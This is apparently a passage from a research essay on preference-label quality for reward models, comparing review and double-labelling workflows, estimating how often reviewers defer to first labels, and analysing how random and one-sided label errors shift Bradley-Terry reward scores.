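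Most preference projects that use review have the more experienced person do the reviewing. Based on the Scottish evidence, these reviewers will probably follow the first label relatively rarely. The risk is greater when a project recruits reviewers from the same pool as the labellers, because some reviewers will then check the work of people they consider better than themselves.

### Correcting a parser's output

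In the screening studies, each woman had one first decision, which only some second readers saw. Berzak and colleagues instead gave people several different first labels for the same material to test whether the final labels would depend on the first ones.

Berzak and colleagues used 360 sentences from essays by learners of English, containing 6,979 words and punctuation marks. For each word, the annotator gave its part of speech, the word it depends on, and the relation between the two. In "you need help", for instance, "help" depends on "need" and is its object. Programs called parsers can do this automatically. They used two that were about equally accurate, Turbo and RBG, each with its own program for tagging parts of speech.

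Five MIT students, each with two months of training and several months of experience, did the annotating and reviewing. For each sentence, the researchers randomly assigned their roles. One student annotated the sentence from scratch, a second reviewed that annotation, a third reviewed Turbo's output, and a fourth reviewed RBG's. The reviewers did not know whether they were checking a person's work or a program's. To discourage them from approving everything without looking, the form put a sign beside every word, and reviewers had to delete the signs to approve the annotation.

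This produced three finished versions of the same sentences. The table shows how often each parser's output matched each version on both the other word and the relation.

| Finished version | Match with Turbo | Match with RBG |
|---|---|---|
| Person's annotation, reviewed | 82.29% | 82.05% |
| Turbo's output, reviewed | 89.16% | 84.86% |
| RBG's output, reviewed | 84.42% | 87.87% |

The two parsers did equally well when scored against the version that people had made from scratch, but each did much better against the reviewed version of its own output. A researcher who compared the parsers using either reviewed version would have wrongly concluded that one was much better than the other.

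The same figures give a rough estimate of d. Turbo's output differed from the human version on 17.71% of words, but reviewers who saw that output changed only 10.84%, so d is 1 − 10.84/17.71, or 0.39. For RBG it is 0.32, and for the parts of speech it is 0.49 with either program. These estimates are rough because two people produced the human version. One person working alone would have left more slips and probably differed from the parser a little more often, which would make d higher.

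Following a parser is harmful only if the parser is worse than the person. To check whether it was, the fifth student, acting as judge, ranked the versions blind wherever they differed. The judges preferred the human version to the reviewed Turbo version on 62% to 64% of the disputed items, and to the reviewed RBG version on 57% to 61%. They chose the human version 74% to 85% of the time when a reviewer had approved something that only one parser proposed and that both the other parser and the human version disagreed with. Where both parsers had proposed the same thing, the judges were closer to evenly split, at 52% to 58%.

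Most of the damage therefore came from mistakes that only one parser made. When reviewers approved something the two parsers agreed on, the judges often thought it was about as good as what people had written on their own.

This appears to contradict the Penn Treebank experiment, in which corrected tags were closer to the benchmark than hand-made ones. But Berzak and colleagues had a second person review the hand-made version, while only one person worked on each of the others, and this may explain some of the judges' preference. The evidence that reviewers followed the parsers does not depend on the judges, so it is stronger than the evidence that following them made the annotations worse.

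### When the first label comes from an AI model

Beck and colleagues tested what makes people accept or reject suggestions they believe come from AI. They showed 2,784 crowd-workers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a claim, for instance that emissions of a certain type in 2020 were 533 tonnes "according to the AI". The worker marked the claim correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the claims themselves so that they could control where the errors were.

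Beck and colleagues randomly varied three features of the task. Half of the workers had to enter the right value whenever they rejected a claim, while the others only had to reject it. The first three claims were all correct for half of the workers and all wrong for the rest. Half could earn a bonus of £0.75 if they were among the most accurate tenth. The researchers then scored everyone on the remaining seven tables, four of which came with a wrong claim.

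Workers changed fewer claims when they had to enter the correct value. They accepted more wrong claims but also rejected fewer right ones. Their unadjusted accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the workers' characteristics and the time they took. Extra work seems to make people reluctant to change any label, whether it is right or wrong. Requiring a justification could therefore help in a preference project where most first labels are right but reviewers often change good ones.

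The first three claims had no detectable effect on what workers did later, so a few early mistakes did not make them noticeably more cautious. The bonus made no meaningful difference either. It may have been too small, or workers may already have been trying as hard as they could.

Attitudes to AI, which about 1,230 of the workers had answered questions on a week earlier, mattered more. Workers who viewed AI favourably accepted more wrong claims and were less accurate than sceptics, even after Beck and colleagues allowed for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. Sceptics rejected more correct claims but made up for it by catching more errors. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so some other trait that sceptics share may be responsible for the difference.

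We can't calculate d from this experiment because every worker saw the suggestions, but the results show how easily one could mistake confusion for deference. Workers caught 82% of claims with a mistyped number and about 77% of those that gave a value from the wrong year or type of emission. They caught only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules, mostly because they were confused by the rules rather than because they deferred to the AI. Workers who deferred would have accepted a correct claim about the company BlackBerry that required the same sort of understanding, and only 21% accepted it.

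*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* did include people who saw no suggestions. Its main experiment used 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Five people marked which of 20 themes, such as family influence or mistrust, each excerpt contained. Some groups also saw the themes that GPT-4 had chosen, either in an unlabelled list, in a list labelled as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the form.

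Without suggestions, a majority of the five annotators chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had chosen. When they saw the suggestions, the majority chose between 81% and 87%, depending on the display. All five agreed on 8% of GPT-4's themes without suggestions and on 38% when the themes were already highlighted. With suggestions from another model, Llama 3.1, the majority chose 65%.

The estimator gives a d between 0.68 and 0.78 for the GPT-4 figures. But that is the rate for a majority of five people, and voting exaggerates how much the suggestions influence each person. Suppose that each annotator would choose a suggested theme 45% of the time alone and 70% of the time after seeing it. Each annotator's d would be 1 − 30/55, or 0.45, but the majority would choose the theme 41% of the time without suggestions and 84% with them, close to what happened. Excerpts and themes vary in difficulty,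 so this example only illustrates how far the two rates can differ.

The suggestions changed the results that a researcher would have reported. Without them, "basing decisions on data" was the rarest motive for getting vaccinated, appearing in 4 excerpts, but with them it appeared in 19. GPT-4's average F1, a score that penalizes both missed and wrongly added themes, rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when the researchers used the assisted labels as the answer key. Each parser's score rose in much the same way on its own reviewed output. A developer who checks a model's preference labels by showing them to reviewers should expect the model's score to be similarly inflated.

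Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this, since annotators with suggestions failed simple comprehension questions no more often than the others. They may have found the suggestions persuasive, or the suggestions may have reminded them of themes they would otherwise have overlooked. A reminder is useful when there are 20 themes to keep in mind, but it should have less effect with a preference pair, where both possible answers are already on the screen.

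### Why people also resist other opinions

Research on advice-taking has found a seemingly opposite tendency. In a typical experiment, people estimate a quantity, hear someone else's estimate and then revise their own. They usually move toward the other estimate, but less than would give the most accurate answer on average. Psychologists call this egocentric discounting. One explanation is that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not for the other person's.

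Beck and colleagues cite research on algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen an algorithm make a mistake become less willing to rely on it, even when it does better than humans overall. They also cite work showing that people can rely too much on automated advice, and conclude that how much people rely on it depends partly on how difficult the task is and how much they know about AI.

These findings are compatible with reviewers following the first label. In the usual advice experiment, people commit to an answer before they hear another one, so they have something to defend. A reviewer normally sees the first label before reading either response. The experiments also measure how far people adjust a number, whereas a reviewer chooses between two responses, and a small adjustment can reverse a close choice.

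Suppose a reviewer judges pairs on a scale from −3 to 3, as the HelpSteer annotators did, but in finer steps. Suppose also that she gives the first label little weight, so that seeing it moves her judgement half a point towards it. Consider only the pairs on which the first label is B and she would have chosen A on her own. If her preference for A on these pairs is spread evenly between 0 and 3 points, she switches to B on a sixth of them, so d is 0.17. If the pairs are closer and her preference for A is spread evenly between 0 and 1, she switches on half of them, so d is 0.5.

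### What to expect with preference pairs

None of these experiments used preference pairs, so the best we can do is compare the conditions.

| Task | Source of first label | Estimated d | Decisions per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening, after a recall | Expert colleague | 0.15 | One |
| Breast screening, after no recall | Expert colleague | About 0 | One |
| Dependency relations | Parser | 0.32–0.39 | One set for every word |
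| Parts of speech | Tagging program | 0.49 | One for every word |
| Themes in conversations | GPT-4 | 0.68–0.78 for a majority of five, lower for individuals | Up to 20 |

The estimates are highest where each item required many small decisions, most of which a reviewer could leave unchanged without anyone noticing. A preference pair, like a mammogram, requires only one decision, which is a reason to expect reviewers to follow the first label less often. Another reason is that preference reviewers are usually senior to the people they check.

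Other conditions point to a higher rate among preference reviewers. Screening readers train extensively, examine at least 5,000 mammograms a year, and know that a mistake can be fatal. A preference reviewer has less at stake. She may be paid for each pair, and many of her pairs will be close, as in the example where half a point was enough to reverse half of her choices. If the first label comes from a model she considers more knowledgeable than herself, she may be in the position of the junior Scottish reader.

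For a careful human reviewer who checks a less experienced colleague, a d between 0.15 and 0.4 seems a reasonable guess, but a developer would do better to measure it. The rate might be close to zero on clear factual pairs, and it could be well above 0.4 on close pairs with a fluent justification beside the label.

The screening results also suggest measuring d separately for different kinds of label. Readers in England followed one decision and not the other, and preference reviewers might do the same. A reviewer who sees the longer response marked as better can easily find something in it to justify the label, such as an extra example or a caveat. She may find it harder to justify a label that favours a short answer she dislikes.

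If so, a review could turn random errors into one-sided ones. Suppose that the longer response is better in 50 of 100 pairs and the shorter one in the rest, and that the first labeller gets 10 wrong in each group. The reviewer would judge every pair correctly on her own, but she follows 30% of the labels that favour the longer response and none of those that favour the shorter one. She corrects all 10 labels that wrongly favour the shorter response and 7 of the 10 that wrongly favour the longer one. That leaves 3 of the original 20 errors, all favouring the longer response.

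## Which workflow leaves fewer errors, and at what cost

A reviewer who follows some wrong labels can still leave few errors if the first labeller's work helps her notice things she would have missed. To see which effect is stronger, researchers have to run both workflows on the same kind of material and count the errors against a reference. The few who have done so mostly studied data extraction, in which people copy details such as patient numbers and results from reports of medical trials into a form. Researchers then pool the results in a meta-analysis to estimate how well a treatment works. Medical researchers call the review workflow verification.

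### Thirty trials of melatonin

In *Comparison of single versus double data extraction*, Buscemi, Vandermeer and colleagues compared the workflows on 30 trials of melatonin for sleep disorders. For each trial, one pair of people extracted the data independently and settled their differences by discussion or with a third person's help. In a separate pair, one person extracted the data and the other verified the extracted data.

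Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper (2017) report in *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* that having one person extract data and another verify it produced 21.7% more errors than having two people extract it independently. Verification took 49 minutes less on average, a 36% saving, which implies about 87 minutes instead of 136.

The 21.7% is a relative increase. If independent extraction had left errors in 15% of the items, verification would have left them in about 18%, not 37%. Mathes and colleagues call the figure a "risk difference" in their text, which would mean percentage points, but their table correctly reports it as relative.

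With only four people and one topic, the result may reflect the people more than the methods. If the same two always worked together, the more careful pair would have made its method look better. The reference also came from one person's extraction, which an experienced statistician verified. If verifiers tend to miss errors, the reference probably contained some, and independent extractors who got those items right would have been marked wrong. That would have favoured verification, which still did worse.

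The extra errors hardly affected the medical results of six meta-analyses. The pooled estimates from the two methods differed slightly, but none differed significantly from the reference. Errors can affect pooled estimates more than this. Mathes and colleagues also describe a study that re-extracted two trials from each of 27 published meta-analyses. In 63% of the meta-analyses, at least one of the two trials had a substantial error. Of ten such meta-analyses, seven also had a wrong pooled estimate.

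### A randomised trial with 52 people

A larger trial tested Data Abstraction Assistant, a program that lets the first person link each entry on the form to the passage it came from. Saldanha, Schmid and colleagues (2016) describe the design in *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction*. They paired people who had published at least three research summaries with people who had published fewer. Each pair extracted data from six articles, two by each of three methods, with the methods in random order.

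For verification, with or without the program, the less experienced person filled in the form, and the more experienced one could then change any entry or ask to discuss it. For independent extraction, each filled in the form, and then they agreed on a final version. A third person was not allowed to settle disputes.

Twenty-six pairs took part. Saldanha, Smith and colleagues reported an early analysis in *Data Abstraction Assistant, a new tool, saves time without compromising the accuracy*. The error rates differed slightly in the final analysis.

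| Method | Errors, early analysis | Errors, final analysis | Time per article, early analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification with the program | 18% | 17% | About 90 minutes |
| Verification without it | 17% | 16% | About 90 minutes |
| Independent extraction | 17% | 15% | 142 minutes |

In the study's final analysis, the odds of an error were 12% higher for verification with the program than for independent extraction (95% confidence interval 3% to 22%). The odds for verification with the program were also 8% higher than for ordinary verification, but that difference could be due to chance. Dividing the first ratio by the second implies that the odds for ordinary verification were only about 4% higher than for independent extraction, and there may well be no real difference between those two.

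The final analysis also implies that ordinary verification took about 66 minutes less per article than independent extraction. The forms had a median of 121 items, so one percentage point is about 1.2 errors per article. If the one-point difference is real, independent extraction took nearly an extra hour for each error it prevented.

Independence probably added so little because the two people often made the same mistakes. In *Does level of experience matter when abstracting data for systematic reviews?*, E, Saldanha and colleagues report that, before the independent pairs discussed their entries, the more experienced people were wrong on 19% of items and the less experienced on 21%. If their errors had been unrelated, both would have been wrong on only 4% of items, and they would have had to settle a third of their disputes incorrectly to end up with 15% wrong. If they settled every dispute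 correctly, both must have been wrong on the same 15% of items. The true overlap is probably somewhere between 4% and 15%.

Many of the errors were also ones that two people could easily both make. For outcomes and results, omissions were nine times as common as wrong entries (45% against 5%). When two people leave the same box blank, their forms match, so they have no disagreement to discuss.

Verification did better than the earlier formula for review predicts. The formula puts the final error rate between the first person's 21% and the verifier's 19%, but the actual rate was 16% or 17%. The formula assumes that the verifier either copies an answer or replaces it with the one she would have given alone. But in data extraction, she can keep a result the first person found in a footnote, even if she might have missed it herself, and add another that the first person overlooked.

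A preference label is a single choice, with no parts to combine, so only a written reason could help a reviewer in this way.

The program's links didn't reduce errors, which suggests that highlighting the evidence may not make reviews more accurate. This may be because a link helps the verifier check what the first person entered but doesn't help them find what that person left out. Likewise, if a preference labeller highlights a wrong date in B but misses an invented quotation in A, the highlight won't help the reviewer find the quotation.

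The trial also differs from preference labelling in how it settled disputes. It had no third person to arbitrate, so the more experienced member of an independent pair could insist on her answer, much as a reviewer would. A separate arbiter would have added a new judgement and might have lowered the independent method's error rate.

Many errors remain in data extraction even with a second person. In *Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 100 participants extract data from trials of drugs and of other treatments. About 60% to 65% of the extracted studies contained an error before double-checking, and about 40% to 45% still did afterwards. The trial randomised only the type of treatment, so it doesn't show which way of checking works better.

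### Finding solar panels

Blushtein-Livnon, Svoray and Dorman (2024), in *Performance of Human Annotators in Object Detection and Segmentation*, compared majority voting with successive review. They asked 24 geoinformatics students to mark small solar panels on aerial photographs of the Negev desert. Half of the students worked in teams of three who marked the same image independently, and an object counted as a panel if at least two had marked it. In the other teams, one student marked the image, a second corrected it and a third corrected it again.

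Precision, the share of marked objects that really were panels, was 0.03 higher with the independent vote, just inside the usual limit for statistical significance (p = 0.048). Recall, the share of real panels that a team found, did not differ significantly. When the researchers compared the outlines students drew around the panels, precision was 0.12 higher with the vote. The review teams may have covered more of each panel's area, but that difference was uncertain (p = 0.08).

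Each arrangement had only four teams, and the paper reports 30 comparisons of this kind, so the result for detection could easily be due to chance. The reference again came from review. One expert marked the panels, another annotator reviewed them, and four more experts then had to agree on the result.

A majority vote among three students removes any mark that only one of them made. This eliminates errors such as a solar water heater mistaken for a panel, but it also discards real panels that the other two students overlooked, which may be why recall did not improve. In every arrangement, students missed panels more often than they marked something else as a panel.

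Both arrangements used three people, so team size doesn't explain the difference in precision. Extra people did help, raising precision by an average of 0.035 across both kinds of team compared with students working alone. The two kinds differed by 0.03, so the voting teams were about 0.05 above individuals and the review teams about 0.02.

But unlike reviewers in a chain, the voters couldn't influence each other. All three of their judgements also counted, whereas the last reviewer in a chain can overrule everyone before her. We can't tell from the experiment how much each difference contributed, but we can calculate it for an invented case with preference pairs. Suppose three people working alone would each get 20% of pairs wrong, with unrelated errors. When they can see the previous person's label, they follow it 30% of the time.

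| Arrangement | Final error rate |
|---|---|
| All three label blind and the majority wins | 10.4% |
| Each sees the previous label and the majority wins | 15.3% |
| Each sees the previous label and the last person decides | 20.0% |

In this case, independence and counting every vote each account for about half of the improvement. The last row would be 20% however often the reviewer followed the first label, because a reviewer who is no better than the first labeller replaces as many good labels as bad ones. English breast screening is a better test of independence alone, because both arrangements sent disputes to arbitration. Blinding made no clear difference there to the number of cancers found.

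### Typing the same data twice

Typing data from paper forms into a computer takes much less judgement than data extraction. *Error rates of data processing methods in clinical research* (2025) combines results from 93 papers published between 1978 and 2008. The pooled error rate was 0.29% of fields when one person typed the data and 0.14% when two people did. It was 6.57% for abstracting medical records, where people have to find and interpret the information first.

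On 10,000 fields, double entry would prevent about 15 errors but would require typing every field again. The error rates behind this estimate come from different studies, so the real benefit could be larger or smaller. The meta-analysis does not pool results for single entry followed by a visual check, the closest equivalent to review. We can therefore use it to estimate what a second typist adds, but not to compare a second typist with a reviewer.

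If the two typists' errors were unrelated and someone settled every mismatch correctly, fewer than 1 field in 100,000 would still be wrong, compared with the 140 in 100,000 that the pooled rate implies. One likely reason for the gap is that two people can easily misread the same unclear entry in the same way, though they rarely make the same typing mistake. Goldberg, Niemierko and Turchin (2008), in *Analysis of Data Errors in Clinical Research Databases*, used double entry to check several databases at one medical centre and detected error rates of 2.3% to 26.9%. Some of these errors came from mistyping and others from misinterpreting the original information.

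With preference pairs, a wrong click is like a typing mistake, while a false claim that sounds plausible is more like an unclear entry.

### Experience, training and help from a model

Review is most attractive when the reviewer is more accurate than the labeller, but experience is a poor guide to accuracy. In a data-extraction study described by Mathes and colleagues, median error rates were about 24% to 28% at every level of experience. The main difference was that the least experienced people took longer. In the aerial-image experiment, six students with an average of 22 months' professional annotation work were no more accurate than the rest. Giving their marks double weight did not improve detection, and it lowered the precision of the outlines by 0.10.

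Experience can still help on the difficult parts of a task. In the Data Abstraction Assistant trial, the more experienced people had only a slightly lower overall error rate than their partners, but E and colleagues found that their odds of an error on outcomes and results were about half as high. A preference project would do better to select reviewers by testing them on the kind of pairs they will review than by their years of experience.

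Training may matter more than the choice of workflow. *Comparing Medical Record Abstraction (MRA) Error Rates in an Observational Study* describes a project that combined formal training with continuous quality control. Its error rate was between 1.04% and 2.57%, depending on whether empty fields were counted, which is at least four percentage points below the average in earlier studies. The studies used different records and definitions of error, so training may not explain the whole difference. Still, the difference is much larger than the one or two percentage points between the methods in the randomised trial.

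*Artificial intelligence assisted data extraction* compared data extraction with and without help from a large language model on 9,341 items from 63 studies. The error rate was 9.0% with the model's help and 11.0% without it, and major errors were about equally common. The two methods agreed on only 77.2% of items. Some mismatches may have been harmless differences in wording, but others were probably mistakes that only one method made. If so, a model might be more useful as an independent second labeller, with a person settling disagreements, than as a source of first labels for a person to approve.

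### What preference pairs would cost

Verification saved time in the randomised trial because checking was quicker than extracting. If each independent extractor took 60 to 70 of the 142 minutes for double extraction, and the pair spent the rest settling differences, the verifier took only 20 to 30 of the 90 minutes for extraction with verification. That is about 30% to 50% of the time an extraction took. Thorough checking often requires rereading much of the article, so some verifiers probably didn't check everything.

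A careful preference reviewer still has to read both responses, so she saves less time. She may also be an expert who costs more than the labellers, but the medical studies compared only time, not pay. The table gives the cost of checking 1,000 pairs, as a multiple of the cost of one ordinary label, if the two labellers disagree on 224 pairs, as in the earlier example with correlated errors, and settling a dispute takes as long as labelling a pair.

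| Workflow | Expert paid the same as labellers | Expert paid three times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Two labels and an expert arbiter | 2,224 | 2,672 |
| Expert review taking 30% of labelling time | 1,300 | 1,900 |
| Expert review taking 50% of labelling time | 1,500 | 2,500 |
| Expert review taking 80% of labelling time | 1,800 | 3,400 |

If everyone earns the same, review is cheaper in every row. If the expert earns three times as much as the labellers, double labelling becomes cheaper once a review takes more than about 56% as long as labelling, because the expert arbitrates fewer than a quarter of the pairs instead of reviewing all of them.

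Under the same assumptions, double labelling leaves 11.0% of labels wrong. A reviewer as accurate as the arbiter, with a following rate between 0.15 and 0.4, would leave 11.5% to 14% wrong, which is 5% to 27% more errors. The results of both medical comparisons fall within that range, but this may be a coincidence because the error rates used here are invented. At equal pay, and with reviews that take 80% of the labelling time, double labelling would cost 424 more units and prevent 5 to 30 errors. Each prevented error would cost as much as 14 to 85 ordinary labels.

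Preference pairs vary too much for one workflow to be better on all of them. For a long technical answer, the first labeller may spend half an hour finding a faulty step in a proof, which a reviewer can confirm in two minutes. This resembles data extraction, and review could be both cheaper and more accurate than double labelling. With two short chat replies, reviewing a label takes about as long as choosing independently, and the reviewer gets almost no useful information from the first label. I expect double labelling to leave fewer errors there, if the labellers make different mistakes and the arbiter is good at settling disputes.

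## What labelling errors do to a reward model

In the last cost comparison, double labelling left 11.0% of labels wrong and review left 11.5% to 14%. The effect of such errors on a reward model depends heavily on their direction. Random flips, which are equally likely in either direction, weaken what the model learns. One-sided errors, which favour one kind of response, can make it learn the opposite of what people want, even when fewer than a fifth of the labels are wrong.

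### Random flips

Suppose a share p of people prefer response A to response B, and slips reverse a share q of the labels at random. A can win a label in two ways. Either the labeller prefers A and records A, which has probability p(1 − q), or the labeller prefers B and records A by mistake, which has probability (1 − p)q. Adding the two gives

observed share for A = (1 − 2q)p + q

If 80% of people prefer A and errors flip 20% of labels, A wins 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.20, or 68%, of the labels. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a win share of s corresponds to a score gap of ln(s / (1 − s)), so the learned gap falls from 1.39 to 0.75.

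A still scores higher than B as long as fewer than half of the labels flip, because the formula implies that A's observed lead over an even split is (1 − 2q) times its true lead. But flips limit how large the learned gap can be. If everyone prefers A and 20% of labels flip, A wins only 80% of the labels, and the learned gap is 1.39. With clean labels, a response that only 80% of people preferred would get the same gap.

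Smaller gaps between scores don't always matter. If a developer uses a reward model to pick the best of several responses, the model only has to put them in the right order, as Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. The size of the gaps does matter in reinforcement learning, because developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward when the language model strays from its original behaviour. Smaller gaps then change the language model less, although the developer can compensate by lowering the penalty.

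Random flips do more harm when labels are scarce. If 55% of people prefer A, B will come out ahead by chance in 16% of samples of about 100 clean labels. If 20% of the labels are randomly flipped, that rises to 27%. Collecting more labels solves this problem, as in the earlier budget example.

### One-sided errors

Suppose that careful labellers would prefer the longer response in 40% of comparisons, and that hurried labellers wrongly choose it in 30% of the others. The longer response then wins 40% + 0.30 × 60%, or 58%, of the labels. The learned gap moves from −0.41 to +0.32, so the reward model favours longer responses when people prefer shorter ones.

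Only 18% of the labels are wrong. If the same number of errors had been random flips, the longer response would have won 43.6% of the labels and still ranked below the shorter one. In this example, errors that all favour the longer response reverse the ranking once they exceed 10% of all labels.

Sun and colleagues' derivation of the Bradley–Terry formula helps to explain the difference. They assume that each labeller sees a response's true quality plus a personal bias. The formula follows if the difference between a labeller's biases towards the two responses has a particular bell-shaped distribution centred on zero. Some labellers then favour one response and some the other, so their biases cancel across many labels.

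If all the labellers share a habit that is worth b points to the longer response, the biases no longer centre on zero, and the formula becomes

P(longer preferred) = sigmoid(r(longer) − r(shorter) + b)

The labels don't separate b, the labellers' bias toward longer responses, from real quality, so the reward model adds b to the longer response's score. In the example, b is about 0.73, which is enough to reverse the majority preference in close pairs but not in clear ones. The longer response wins 61% of the labels when the shorter one is better by 0.3 points, but only 22% when the shorter one is better by 2 points.

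### Which errors each workflow leaves

Both workflows catch most random slips. If a reviewer follows both kinds of label equally often, the slips she lets through are still random, so they shrink the score gap between two responses without reversing it.

When errors are one-sided, the result depends on whether the second person shares the habit. The table continues the length example with 100 comparisons. The longer response is better in 40 of them, but the first labels favour it in 58. We assume that people with the habit wrongly choose the longer response in 30% of the comparisons where the shorter one is better, and that people without the habit judge every pair correctly.

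| Check | Wins for the longer response |
|---|---|
| None | 58.0 |
| Reviewer without the habit, following 30% of labels | 45.4 |
| Reviewer without the habit, following 60% of labels | 50.8 |
| Reviewer with the habit, at any following rate | 58.0 |
| Two labellers with the habit who err independently, arbiter without it | 45.4 |
| The same labellers, arbiter who also has the habit | 53.0 |
| Two labellers with the habit who err on the same pairs | 58.0 |

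A reviewer without the habit restores the right order as long as she follows fewer than 56% of the labels. A reviewer with the habit leaves the longer response with 58 wins, because she introduces as many errors in its favour as she removes. Double labelling handles a shared habit somewhat better, since two hurried people won't always show it on the same pairs. But an arbiter with the same habit can still leave the order reversed, and having a second person with different habits may matter more than which workflow is used.

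A reviewer can also introduce a bias that the first labels didn't have. In an earlier example, the reviewer followed only labels that favoured the longer response, and she reduced the errors from 20 to 3. Before her review, the longer response won 50 of the 100 pairs, which was the correct number because the errors cancelled. Afterwards it won 53. The reviewed labels are far more accurate, but a reward model trained on them learns a slight preference for length.

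### Experiments with flipped labels

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) randomly flipped labels in four public preference datasets and trained reward models with between 350 million and 7 billion parameters on them. They conclude that performance is unaffected until 30% to 40% of the labels are flipped, but their results at 30% are less reassuring. The table shows how much of its best accuracy each model kept, with the range across four models.

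| Dataset | Share of best accuracy kept with 30% of labels flipped |
|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 78.9–92.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 93.3–95.4% |
| LMSYS | 92.4–95.4% |
| SafeRLHF | 84.9–94.4% |

These percentages make the models look more robust than they are, because random guessing is already right half the time. Suppose a model's best accuracy is 70%. If it keeps 78.9% of that, its accuracy is 55%, and it has lost about three-quarters of its advantage over guessing. If it keeps 95.4%, its accuracy is 67%, and it still has most of that advantage.

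On the other hand, the datasets contained some errors before the researchers added more. If 20% of the original labels were wrong, flipping 30% at random would leave 38% wrong. The models may therefore have coped with more noise than the researchers added.

Labelling errors make a reward model less confident before they make it much less accurate. As Shen and colleagues flipped more labels, the model's predicted chance that the better response would win moved towards 50%. This matches the derivation, but an accuracy score doesn't show it because it depends only on which response scores higher.

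The lower confidence was partly an improvement, because the original model had been overconfident. On UltraFeedback, the average gap between the model's predicted probabilities and how often it was right fell from 0.183 without added flips to 0.086 with 30%. Predictions moved more quickly towards 50% on HH-RLHF and LMSYS than on the other datasets. Shen and colleagues suspect that HH-RLHF had more errors to begin with, although honest differences of judgement would have the same effect.

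*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes swapping the winner and loser in a randomly chosen share of pairs as the standard protocol for simulating noise. Passing such a test shows that a reward model can cope with random flips. To test whether it can cope with one-sided errors, researchers would have to flip only labels that favour, say, the shorter response.

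### Wrong labels and close pairs

Real errors are spread unevenly across a dataset. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) looked for them in HH-RLHF by training ten reward models on the same pairs in different orders. For each pair, they subtracted the recorded loser's score from the recorded winner's and averaged the result across the ten models. The average was negative for about 25% of the training pairs, meaning the models tended to score the loser higher even though they had trained on the label.

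The researchers then sorted the pairs by average gap, split them into tenths and trained a new reward model on each tenth. On separate pairs, models trained on the lowest two tenths did worse than guessing, those trained on the next two were right about half the time, and the rest did much better. Reversing the labels in the lowest two tenths made those pairs useful training data. Skywork-Reward-V2 later benefited in a similar way from reversing discarded labels.

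To check their sorting, Wang, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 label a separate set of pairs. GPT-4 agreed with 95.6% of the original labels in the 500 pairs with the highest gaps, 54.4% where the gap was near zero, and 16.4% in the 500 with the lowest gaps.

The pairs in the middle are often too close to call. In one, a user asks for help setting up an outdoor running routine. One response asks what kind of running the user likes, and the other asks what kind of program the user wants. The average gap was 0.0027. A label on a pair like this teaches the model very little if it is right and does little direct harm if it is wrong.

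Sun and colleagues include this pattern in their model of labellers, who are right with probability

sigmoid(β × quality gap)

where β measures skill. At β = 0 a labeller guesses. At β = 1 a labeller is right 55% of the time when the gap is 0.2 and 95% of the time when it is 3. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with every score multiplied by β, so with enough data the reward model still learns the right order. The errors also fall mainly on pairs where choosing the wrong response costs least.

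The spread of quality among the responses affects accuracy as much as the labellers' skill does. If quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, labellers with β = 1 get 67.5% of pairs right. Doubling either the spread or β raises this to 77.8%. A developer can therefore reduce errors by generating responses that vary more in quality, without changing the labellers or the workflow.

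Sun and colleagues simulated labellers, using existing reward models to supply the true scores. Reward models trained on pairs of the two middle-ranked responses out of ten often failed to help select better answers. Pairing the best response with the worst reduced the problem. Randomly chosen pairs were about as close in quality as the middle-ranked ones, so ordinary preference datasets may have the same weakness.

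*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) supports the point by proving an upper limit on the quality lost when a developer always picks the response with the highest estimated score. If the reward model's squared error falls to an eighth, this limit also falls to about an eighth when nearly all preferences are clear, but only to half when preferences may be arbitrarily close. Actual losses could be well below the limit in either case.

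Independent labellers disagree most often on close pairs, so an arbiter may spend much of her time on pairs where a random error would do little harm. A reviewer is most likely to follow the first label on these pairs, and she can repeat many of the first labeller's errors without much damage if they are random. But a shared preference for longer responses also has its strongest effect on close pairs, so neither workflow can safely ignore them.

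### Estimates of noise in public datasets

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimated noise in five datasets with a program called Cleanlab. Cleanlab takes a model's predictions for examples the model did not train on and flags an example when those predictions give a different label a high enough probability. The estimated noise rate is the share of examples flagged.

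| Dataset | Source of labels | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 47.77% |

The figures measure disagreement between the labels and a model's predictions. Some of the flagged labels will be mistakes, and others will be correct labels that the model couldn't predict. Pan and colleagues do not report checking the flagged labels by hand.

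The method also treats the datasets differently. HH-RLHF records which of two responses won, but Pan and colleagues train models to score responses one at a time. Their 321,600 examples are about twice the number of training pairs in HH-RLHF, so they seem to have split each pair into a good response and a bad one. Suppose two responses both explain correctly why the sky is blue, and one is slightly clearer. The other would count as bad, but a model that saw it alone could reasonably rate it as good. In HelpSteer, annotators rated each response separately, so the labels don't depend on a comparison the model can't see. The difference between 39% and 3.6% therefore doesn't show that HH-RLHF has eleven times as many errors.

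Other evidence suggests a lower labelling error rate for HH-RLHF. The ten reward models in *Secrets of RLHF* contradicted about 25% of the dataset's labels. Wang, Zheng and colleagues also cite an agreement rate of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd-workers. That rate would mean each group was wrong on about 24.5% of pairs if the groups were equally accurate, their errors were unrelated and every pair had a right answer. These assumptions are doubtful, particularly the last one, but 39% is probably still too high.

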